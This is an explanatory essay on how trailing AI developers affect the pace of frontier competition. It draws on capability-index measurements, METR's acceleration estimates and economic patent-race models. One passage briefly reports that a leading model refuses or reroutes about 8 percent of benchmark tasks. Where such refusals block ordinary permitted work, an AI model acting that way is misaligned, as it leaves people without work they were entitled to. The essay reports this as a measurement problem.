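# How a less capable AI developer affects the pace of frontier competition

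## What it means for one developer to change the pace of the others

A few companies lead the AI industry, and a larger number trail them by some months. How a weaker company affects the speed of the stronger ones now matters in practice to governments, investors and engineers choosing an employer, because many people worry that competition leaves too little time to make powerful AI safe. Economists who study innovation have examined similar contests since the patent-race models of the late 1970s, and several have recently modeled AI races in particular.

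Suppose a developer six months behind the leaders releases a good model, and the leaders would otherwise have reached the next level of capability in eighteen months. The release has no direct effect on that date, since the leaders passed the new model's level half a year earlier. The date changes only if the release changes what other developers do, or if the developer behind later overtakes the leaders. A leader worried about losing its position may put more chips into research and reach the next level sooner. If it is worried about losing customers, it may use those chips to serve them more cheaply and reach the next level later. It may also carry on as planned.

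### The frontier and the companies near it

The *frontier* is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached by a given date, and a *frontier model* is one at or close to that level. The *leader* is the developer with the most capable model, and a *follower* is any developer behind it. *Pace* means how fast the frontier advances, not how often companies release products.

In December 2026 three American companies trade the lead: Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and OpenAI (GPT). OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best model in the world from early 2023 to early 2024. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) counts twenty leading models since then, all from these three companies. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into one capability score. By that score, GPT-4 led for 352 days, while the 17 models that led between February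 2024 and June 2026 did so for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. The leader is therefore often ahead by very little and for only a few weeks, and a company can be a follower one month and the leader the next.

Meta and SpaceXAI in the United States trail the three leaders, as do many Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a Nikkei count cited in NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier since 2023 by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, so a developer six months behind is not unusual.

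Public rankings cover only the models that outsiders can test, but companies also hold newer models that they have not released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of AI competition, therefore includes a deployment lag, during which a new capability is invisible to rivals and earns nothing. The frontier, strictly defined, includes those unreleased models, so a rival reacting to a release is reacting to a capability that has already existed for some time.

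Developers watch one another's releases mainly because customers do. Vercel runs a service that passes software developers' requests to many AI providers. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026) reports that, in Vercel's data, a typical model reaches peak use within four weeks of launch and has a "half-life" of about six weeks. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* reports that six in ten of the teams that switched models also switched company, but cautions that people who sign up for Vercel's service want to switch easily. The figures therefore probably overstate how readily customers switch in the market as a whole. Still, a company that sells to customers like Vercel's has to pay attention to its rivals' latest releases. Followers also measure themselves against the leaders. Mint's *The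 next AI race won't be about the smartest model* reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, told staff that a coming model had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Four meanings of "speeding up the race"

People who say that a company speeds up the race may mean any of four things:

- **Faster capability gains.** The pace rises, and the next level of capability arrives at an earlier date.
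- **Earlier releases.** Companies bring finished models to the public sooner, or put out more versions of them.
- **More spending.** Companies lay out more on chips, data centres and staff.
- **Less safety work.** Companies give less time or computing power to testing models and making them safe.

Writers easily conflate these. The forum discussion *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* is about capability gains, since "timelines" are the dates at which powerful AI arrives. Its answer is "at least a little", mainly because Anthropic's presence presses OpenAI to "rush things out the door a bit with less care". That reason concerns release dates and safety work, and it could be entirely correct even if the date of the next capability level didn't change.

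Releases are the easiest of the four to count, so they are the most likely to be used as a proxy for the rest. The journalist Mark Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, found that Anthropic went from one flagship release every 46 days in the first half of 2026 to one every 26 days in the second half, while OpenAI slowed slightly, from one every 46 days to one every 51. But the time between wholly new flagships barely changed at either company. Many of the extra releases were cheaper or more specialised versions of an existing model. Even a count of wholly new models doesn't measure pace, because one new model can be a much bigger step than another. The industry-wide count is also misleading because a follower that joins the industry raises it even if no other company changes its plans. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, puts the average gap between releases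 at 29 days in 2024 and 8 days in the first half of 2026, and attributes much of the change to new entrants.

The debate over slowing down involves the same confusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly, and said explicitly that this did not mean halting training. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* then judged that the products of early October "did not look like a pause". But those products were a cheaper small Claude model, a new ChatGPT interface and a workplace agent from Google, none of which advances the frontier. Their release is therefore weak evidence that the companies were ignoring Amodei's call, though it does not show that they were heeding it either.

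News reports also tend to treat a launch as a response to a rival's launch. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* described Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, as a "resounding response" to Google's Gemini 4 models, the first of which had come out in October. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, so Anthropic had probably begun training it before Google released Gemini 4. In October, Anthropic could still choose the launch date and the price, which it cut by a fifth.

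A numerical example shows how much the four meanings can differ. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models labs that split their computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, a lab gives 45 percent to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. It then takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

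Now suppose a follower releases a cheap, good model and the leader defends its customers. The leader cuts prices, releases a budget version of its existing flagship early, spends more on sales, and, for the whole period, uses half of its research chips to meet the extra demand. Safety work keeps its 5 percent. Releases come earlier and spending rises, but the capability milestone slips from 18 months to 22.1. The delay is only about four months because research has diminishing returns in this calculation (halving the chips cuts the speed by about 30 percent) and the stock of chips doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of them when it reaches the later stages.

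If the leader instead tries to extend its lead by moving ten percentage points of its computing power from customers to research, the same formula gives about 17 months to the milestone. It might release fewer new products in that time. Judging the pace by counting releases would give the wrong direction in both cases. The example assumes that the leader's total stock of chips grows at a fixed rate. If the extra spending went into more chips, some of the delay would disappear.

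### Compared with what?

Saying that a developer changed the pace means comparing the actual world with a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if the developer had been absent, stronger, weaker or less cautious. The choice of counterfactual matters as much as any measurement. For example, suppose a cautious developer is six months behind the leaders, and we know when the next level of capability would arrive in each of four worlds. The dates below are invented.

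| World | Next level arrives in | Effect of the actual developer, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The developer as it is | 18 months | – |
| No such developer | 19 months | One month faster |
| The same developer at the front | 16 months | Two months slower |
| An equally strong, less cautious developer | 17 months | One month slower |

The same facts can support both the claim that this developer speeds up the race and the claim that it slows the race down, depending on the baseline. Two people who disagree about its effect may therefore disagree only about which baseline to use.

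The pattern in the table is plausible. In Gan's model, adding labs makes each lab race harder, as long as the newcomers do not raise the industry's total danger at a given level of research. When one lab shows restraint, its rivals also slow down, but by less. Together, these results mean that a careful lab could speed up the race compared with having no lab in its place, but slow it compared with having a careless lab of equal strength. However, Gan treats the labs as equals, so the model does not show how much a weak entrant matters. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that, for a developer at the front, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

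That essay and a reply to it use different baselines. Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy by comparing the risk from AI with what it would be if the company did not exist. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic could pull standards upward from second place, which compares Anthropic with a version of itself further back. Because the comparisons differ, both men could be right.

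It is hard to estimate what would have happened without a given developer, because its people, money and chips would have gone elsewhere. *Is there an analysis of the common consideration that splitting an AI lab into two*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, discusses a lab founded by staff who leave another one. The two groups now compete instead of cooperating, which should make them hurry. But the split may also lower their combined productivity, and if a rival lab was bound to appear anyway, the new lab should be compared with the one that would have appeared instead. An estimate that removes a company and its resources will tend to overstate the company's effect.

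The comparison with a differently minded developer depends on *safety stance*, meaning how much speed or revenue a developer will give up to reduce risk. Outsiders find this hard to observe, since a delayed release could reflect either caution or a shortage of chips. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it does so only some of the time, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

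Strength and stance may not be independent either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a simulated race leaned more towards the unsafe option. These were people playing a game, not companies, but if companies behave at all similarly, moving a developer from the back to the front also changes how careful it is.

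### How a follower can matter at all

A model below the frontier does not advance it, so its developer can affect the pace only indirectly. A follower can change the leader's effort by making the leader feel less secure or by making the lead less profitable. It can change how much safety work the leader thinks it can do without losing its lead. It can change release dates, if the leader releases a finished model early to keep customers from leaving. It competes for money, chips and staff, and may either take them from the leaders or draw more of them into the industry. It also spreads ideas through published methods and open-weight models that others can learn from for free, although in Gan's model, labs that all published their capability findings at once would slow down because none could get ahead.

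The remaining route is the example a company's policies set for others. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's restricted release of a cybersecurity model "fear-based marketing", and ten days later OpenAI adopted much the same arrangement for its own cybersecurity model (Jordamøn, *The AI Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic's example may have prompted the change, or OpenAI may have looked at what its own model could do and reached the same conclusion.

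## Measuring how far behind a developer is

How hard a follower can push a leader, by any of these routes, depends partly on how close behind it is. Outsiders usually give the gap in months or in points on the scale of a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. No single benchmark can measure the gap for long, because the leading models soon solve nearly all of it and their scores bunch together near 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, avoids this by combining scores from many benchmarks.

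### How the index merges many tests

Suppose models A and B have scores on an old test, and B and C have scores on a harder new one. B's two scores show how much harder the new test is, so A and C can be placed on one scale even though they have no test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, does this for all the models and tests at once. Its method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who took different exams.

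Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. The slope sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model five capability points better should score 62 percent. The same five-point gap is much harder to see on an easy benchmark. If the first model is 40 points above the difficulty, the two models should score 98.2 and 98.9 percent.

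Before fitting the curves, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. If it knows that some of a benchmark's questions are faulty, it also makes the best attainable score count as 100 percent. The formula doesn't fix the size of a point, so *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. Those two models came out about 13 months apart.

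### Scores in the second half of 2026

The table shows each developer's best model in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The last column gives the number of months between that model's release and the first release, by any developer, of a model that scored at least as high.

| Developer | Best model | Released in 2026 | ECI (90% interval) | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | Led |
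| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | Led |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 16 July | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 5.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | 4.9 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 13 August | 155.2 (153.5–157.2) | 6.2 |
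| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 5.9 |

These estimates in months are less exact than they look. The top score rises only when a better model is released, so a tiny difference in score can move the matching date from one release to another. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored less than a tenth of a point below Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Treating that as a tie would put Meta 7.8 months behind instead of 5.9.

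The top scores have risen a lot since September. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous high of 169 from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Epoch AI's earlier trend pointed to about 168 for that week, with a 90 percent range of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2's score was at the top of the range.

### From points to months

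Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, going from 169 to 174 takes about 4.3 months. At twice the rate, it takes about 2.1 months. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the best score rose by only six points a year, and the same five points would have taken ten months.

The leaders probably now move faster than 14 points a year. METR, an evaluation organisation, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews with staff and a review of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The main measurement used AECI,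 Anthropic's version of the index. Anthropic's scores on it have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The factor of two is very uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also acknowledged that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the speed-up look too large. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that it also fits well with a one-off jump from Anthropic's larger Mythos models,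 followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate.

Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The public version keeps the AECI estimates and the broad conclusions. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include the detailed description of the data and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his statement in full.

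Public scores provide a rough check. The best ECI score rose by 11.5 points between Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, or about 28 points a year. That is twice the old trend and matches METR's estimate. But this rate is calculated from only two scores, each uncertain by about three points either way, so the real rate could be much lower.

If the leaders have sped up, points and months no longer move together. Suppose a follower starts five points behind, which is 4.3 months at the old rate, and the leader then doubles its speed to 28 points a year. A year later the gap depends on what the follower does:

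| Follower's progress over the year | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Also doubles its speed at once | 5 | 2.1 |
| Repeats each of the leader's advances 4.3 months later | 10 | 4.3 |
| Continues at 14 points a year | 19 | 8.1 |

"Months" here means the time since the leader passed the follower's present level. In the middle row, the follower copies the leader as quickly as before, but its gap in index points has doubled. The follower in the top row has halved its delay, which the steady gap in points doesn't show.

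Which row is realistic depends on who benefits from AI help with research. A leader can use its newest model before anyone else. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, from The Indian Express, reports that staff with the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these quick polls as very weak evidence, and a company may not speed up as much as its individual staff do. Followers can also rent the leaders' public models and get some of the same help a little later. A follower with much less computing power therefore seems most likely to fall between the middle and bottom rows.

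### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese models at seven months, but the lag has varied a lot. When open-weight models are dated against Epoch AI's September data, as in the table of developers, DeepSeek-R1 was about one month behind the frontier in January 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was almost seven months behind that November, and Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind in July 2026.

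Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, explain this pattern as a cycle in which a leading lab finds a new way to make models more useful and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. They divide the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and test each era's models on benchmarks from that time. In each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model. This measures how quickly followers copy a breakthrough, not how far they are behind the current leader, which may have improved several times by then. The researchers also say that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, so its one-month lag on the index probably understates how far behind it was.

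The measured gap depends on the benchmark, even on a single day. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes a rival to the ECI. Kimi K3 scored 57 points on that index in July, one more than Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. On the ECI, Opus 4.8 leads by less than half a point. The gap also varies by field. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, also from The Decoder, puts Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 only two points behind GPT-5.5 in engineering. But in strategy and operations, the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, trailed Fable 5 by 12 points.

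Revising an index can change the measured gap between developers even when no one has released a new model. In September, Artificial Analysis updated its tests twice in a week, dropping one that leading models had nearly solved and adding harder ones. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reported that the updates cut Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra from five points to two and then to zero. An estimate in months based on the five-point lead would have been out of date within days.

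### Where the measurement fails

**Unreleased models.** METR saw three recent Anthropic models that were still internal, so public scores didn't include them. The newest, Model 4, finished training in September or October. The Chinese article *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (新智元, 2026) gives its AECI score as 178.6, against 174.5 for the best public Claude model at the time. AECI and ECI are separate scales, so these scores can't be compared with Fable 5.2's ECI score of 174. dprkay estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year, so the gap between the two models equals about 1.7 months of progress.

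Followers have unreleased models too, so the correction to the public gap is the difference between the two developers' deployment lags. If the leader holds a model for two months before release and the follower holds one for two weeks, the real gap is about a month and a half longer than the public one.

In August, Google's best model on the ECI was one of its cheaper Flash models, which put Google five months behind. Google released Gemini 4 in October, and by early November Gemini 4 Carbon was first on the Artificial Analysis index, until Fable 5.2 overtook it (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). Most of the apparent gap came from Google's release schedule, since its research had not advanced five months in ten weeks. When companies trade first place, it makes more sense to treat the gap between them as roughly zero, give or take a couple of months,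 than to measure it from whoever leads that week.

A developer that trails overall can still lead in the one field a particular customer cares about, or on price. Hindustan Times lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9 percent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 51.4, although Carbon was almost nine points behind on a coding test. One number can't represent both results. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* scores four kinds of skill separately because the same problem arises when people are included. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on expert science questions, while many models do the reverse.

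No capability index includes price. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by 12 points in strategy and operations, but it cost $0.03 a task, against $3.48 for Fable 5. For a buyer whose tasks both models can do, DeepSeek is not behind, and that affects the leaders' revenue even if it doesn't show who will reach the next level of capability first.

Claude Fable 5 refuses some sensitive requests or hands them to an older model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on about 8 percent of the tasks when Artificial Analysis tested it. Testers must decide whether to count the older model's answer, count a failure or leave the task out. The first two choices can make a leader with heavy safeguards look closer to its followers than it is.

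### A procedure for estimating the gap

The steps below produce a range. Kimi K3 in July 2026 serves as the example.

1. **Choose the model, the date and the field.** Use the follower's best model. If the question is about competition for programmers, say, use coding scores as well as the overall index.
2. **Date the frontier's arrival at that level.** OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to score at least as high as Kimi K3, on 5 March 2026. That makes the lag 4.4 months.
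3. **Repeat this for both ends of the follower's score interval.** For Kimi K3, the ends give 2.8 and 7.1 months.
4. **Convert the gap in points at a slow and a fast rate.** Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5. That is 4.4 months at 14 points a year, and 2.2 months at 28.
5. **Compare with a second index.** On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5 had passed Kimi K3's level five weeks earlier, so the lag there was at least five weeks. If a second index contradicts the range, widen it.
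6. **Correct for unreleased models.** Add the leader's deployment lag and subtract the follower's. If neither is known, raise the top of the range by about two months, roughly what Model 4's lead was worth.

For Kimi K3 this gives a gap of two to nine months, with four or five months the best single guess.

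## Whether a weaker rival makes the leader work faster

A follower four or five months behind, as Kimi K3 was in July 2026, could worry the leader a great deal or hardly at all. Economists study such questions with models of *patent races*, in which several firms try to make the same discovery and the first to succeed wins a prize. Some of these models imply that any rival with a chance of winning makes the leader work faster. In others, a follower that has visibly fallen behind gives up, and the leader slows down. The models differ mainly in whether the follower could still reach the next discovery first.

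### A rival that might win at any moment

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that spending more on research raises a firm's *success rate*, its chance of making the discovery per unit of time. With a success rate of 0.25 a year, a firm has about a 22 percent chance of succeeding in the first year and waits four years on average. Loury's firms pay for all their research at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, kept most of this model but had firms pay year by year until one of them makes the discovery.

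In Lee and Wilde's version, a firm spends x a year and gets a success rate of h(x). Its rivals have a combined success rate of a, the prize is V, and the firm discounts future money at rate r. Leaving aside fixed costs, the race is worth this much to the firm:

value of the race = (hV − x) / (r + a + h)

The numerator is what the firm expects to gain per year while the race lasts. Dividing by the denominator turns that yearly amount into a total. The firm collects the yearly amount only until somebody wins, which happens at rate a + h, and it discounts later money at rate r.

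Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the condition for the best level of spending, which Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, derives in a slightly different form:

h′ × (V − value of the race) = 1

Here h′ is the increase in the success rate from one more unit of yearly spending. Success brings V, but the firm gives up the value of continuing the race. A rival lowers that value because the firm may now lose. This increases the gain from winning soon, so the firm spends more until diminishing returns make the two sides equal again.

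In a numerical example with h = 0.1√x, V = 100 and r = 0.1, spending equals 100h², so doubling the success rate requires four times the spending. The condition becomes h² + 2kh − k = 0, where k = r + a, and the solution is h = √(k² + k) − k.

| Rival | Rival's success rate (a) | Leader's success rate | Leader's yearly spending | Average wait at the leader's rate alone | Average wait until either succeeds |
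|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.232 | 5.4 | 4.3 years | 4.3 years |
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.265 | 7.0 | 3.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Strong | 0.25 | 0.337 | 11.4 | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

The weak rival would need 20 years on average to make the discovery alone, yet it makes the leader spend 31 percent more per year and raises the leader's success rate by 15 percent. The strong rival raises the leader's success rate by 46 percent.

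The last two columns separate the effect of the leader's reaction from that of the rival's chance of success. The weak rival brings the discovery forward by a little over a year. About half of that comes from the leader working harder, and the rest from the possibility that the rival gets there first. The split is similar for the strong rival. The leader's expected total spending falls from 23 with no rival to 22 with the weak rival and 19 with the strong one, because the race ends sooner. Total research spending would therefore be a poor measure of the pace here.

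The table holds the rival's rate fixed, but a real rival would respond. Two identical firms responding to each other would each settle at a success rate of 0.359. If the rival got only half the success rate from the same spending, the leader would settle at 0.294 and the rival at 0.110. So a rival that is worse at research still speeds up the leader, by about a quarter in this case.

Loury's up-front payment adds an opposing effect, because a strong rival makes it more likely that the money is wasted. In his model, a stronger rival makes a firm invest more while a + r is below the firm's own success rate, and less once a + r is above it. With identical competitors, a + r is always above it, so Loury found that each firm spends less as more of them join, even though the first discovery comes sooner. A weak rival, however, keeps a + r below the leader's success rate. With the same numbers and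 x as a single payment, the leader's success rate is 0.305 alone, 0.328 against the weak rival and 0.354 against the strong one. It drops to 0.286 only against a rival with a success rate of 1. The two papers differ on races among many equal firms, but in both, a single weak rival makes the leader invest more.

Vickers points out that neither model is properly a race, because nobody can be ahead. Doraszelski (2003) explains that both assume past search does not improve a firm's chances, so a firm that has searched for ten years is as likely to succeed next year as one that started yesterday. "Weak" in the table therefore means unlikely to succeed, not months behind. A follower that repeats each of the leader's advances 4.3 months later has no chance of reaching the next level first, so its a is zero. In this model it has no effect on the leader, however short its delay.

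### When the follower gives up

Past research does matter in the models that Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, published in 1983. In the simplest, a firm's chance of discovery grows with its experience, and both firms gain experience at the same speed. Each can see whether the other is still active. The prize is big enough to support one firm through the whole race but not two. One firm starts slightly earlier, and the argument then runs backwards from the later stages of the race:

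1. If both firms continue, the early starter always has more experience and better odds.
2. Racing against an active rival loses money at first, but becomes worthwhile once a firm has enough experience. The leader reaches that point before the follower does.
3. From then on the leader will not quit. The follower still expects to lose money, so it quits.
4. The follower can foresee this from the start. It would be paying for a race that it is going to abandon, so it never enters.

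An arbitrarily small head start is enough to make the follower give up, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. The leader can then carry on as if it had no rival, and when firms can choose their speed, it picks the cheap, slow one.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar conclusion with firms that take turns to move. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and any effect the rival does have on it is limited to the first stage. In their model, whether a firm is "far enough ahead" depends on the distance to the finish and on how much each firm values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A firm with a worse product but much cheaper research could therefore make its rival give up.

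*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) uses an experimental game that shows how large the effect can be. Two players race to 16 points for a prize of 20. In each round, a player can stand still for free, advance one point for 0.2 or advance two points for 0.8. If both advance, each also gains one point from the other's work. In theory, players who start level both go at full speed and finish in six rounds. If one starts two points ahead, the other quits at once, and the leader advances one point per round and finishes in 14 rounds.

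The effect of a weaker rival depends on the comparison as much as the cautious developer's effect did in the first section. Making an equal rival two points weaker more than doubles the length of the race, but then removing that rival changes nothing because the leader was already ignoring it.

### What brings the pressure back

Fudenberg and colleagues show that the follower may stay in the race instead of retreating if it can *leapfrog*, or jump ahead of, the leader.

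A follower can have a reason to stay in the race, at least for a while, when research has several stages. Suppose firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on the final one. A follower with less experience may get lucky, finish the first stage early and become the favourite. The former leader may even drop out.

Secrecy can also make the leader work faster. If each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, a leader moving at the slow speed may find that its rival has already caught up. A follower one step behind sometimes sprints and sometimes quits, so the leader has to hurry some of the time to guard against a sprint. A larger prize makes the leader hurry more often. A follower two steps behind gives up, whatever the size of the prize. The shorter the delay, the closer the follower must be to keep competing.

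*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) combines luck and visible progress in one model, and finds that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race. Vickers had already calculated a three-stage example in his thesis. The efforts below are success rates from that example, for a prize of 1.

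| Stages left for the leader | Stages left for the follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.308 | 0.190 |

In this calculation, the leader's effort can depend more on how close its rival is than on how many stages remain. With one stage left, the leader works less than half as hard against a rival two stages behind as against a rival one stage behind. It also works harder with two stages left and a rival close behind (0.308) than with one stage left and a distant rival (0.170).

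With one stage left against the follower's two, the leader still wins about 80 percent of the time, but the follower does not quit and the leader does not relax completely. Vickers leaves out discounting, so a firm with no rival would have no reason to hurry and would work as slowly as it could. Compared with that firm, the leader works faster even against the most distant follower in the table.

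He also solved a tug-of-war model, in which a firm wins by getting a set number of stages ahead. The leader works as hard when one stage ahead as when the two firms are level, half as hard when two ahead, and an eighth as hard when three ahead. The pressure from a follower therefore fades much faster than the gap grows.

### Step-by-step innovation and the inverted U

In all these models, a race ends with one discovery. In models of *step-by-step innovation*, the race can continue. A firm that is behind must catch up before it can overtake, and a firm that gets ahead may later lose its lead. According to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Philippe Aghion and co-authors built this into a model of economic growth in 2001. Fudenberg and Koh add a risk of disaster to a model of a race between AI companies.

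In these models, how much a firm innovates depends on how much its profit would rise if it took one more step. Suppose a firm one step ahead earns 10 a year and the firm behind earns nothing. Two level firms earn 4 each if competition is mild, but only 1 each if it is fierce, because they undercut each other. Under fierce competition, a level firm therefore gains 9 instead of 6 by pulling ahead, so it innovates more to escape the competition. But a firm that is behind gains only 1 instead of 4 by catching up, so it innovates less.

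*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines these two effects to explain an *inverted U*, in which innovation first rises and then falls as competition gets tougher. When competition is mild, level firms have little reason to hurry and stay level much of the time, so tougher competition mostly encourages innovation. When competition is fierce, one of two level firms soon takes the lead and the other is slow to catch up. More industries then consist of a leader and a discouraged follower, so further increases in competition reduce innovation.

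In the simplest version of the model, a leader can be only one step ahead, so it gains nothing by innovating again until the follower catches up. A close follower matters because it may soon catch up and force the leader to compete with an equal again.

In a 2002 working paper, Aghion and colleagues tested the theory using UK firms' patents at the US patent office. In the 2005 version, they reported strong evidence of an inverted U. They also confirmed two further predictions. The technological gap between leaders and followers was larger where competition was tougher, and the inverted U was steeper in industries where that gap was smaller.

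The study is useful evidence that closeness between firms changes how they respond to competition, but weaker evidence about how one follower affects one leader. It relates innovation to how tough competition is, and a new follower can change both that toughness and the gap between firms. Patent counts also don't show how quickly the best technology advances.

Vickers modelled a series of discoveries, each of which goes to the firm willing to pay most for it. If two firms compete fiercely on price, the more efficient one wins each new technology and its advantage grows. If they compete less fiercely and each advance is fairly small, the firm behind can have more to gain and may win the next one, so the lead keeps changing hands. Whether a follower overtakes the leader therefore depends partly on how fiercely the firms compete on price, as well as on how good the follower's researchers are.

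### Patent races in the laboratory

Field data rarely reveal how far apart rivals think they are. Experimenters can set the gap themselves, then pay people to play the firms.

In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were a moderate distance behind. The gap between players mostly did not affect investment in the way the theory predicts, and the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. Players who were level did invest more near the end, but players in general invested more as they made progress, which the theory does not explain.

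Kassab and Xie's experiment was kinder to the theory. They had 94 people play 470 races under the rules described earlier, some starting level and others two or four points apart. Players could invest 0, 1 or 2 in each round. Their average efforts came out in the order that the theory predicts:

| Position in the round | Average effort, long races | Average effort, short races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
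| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

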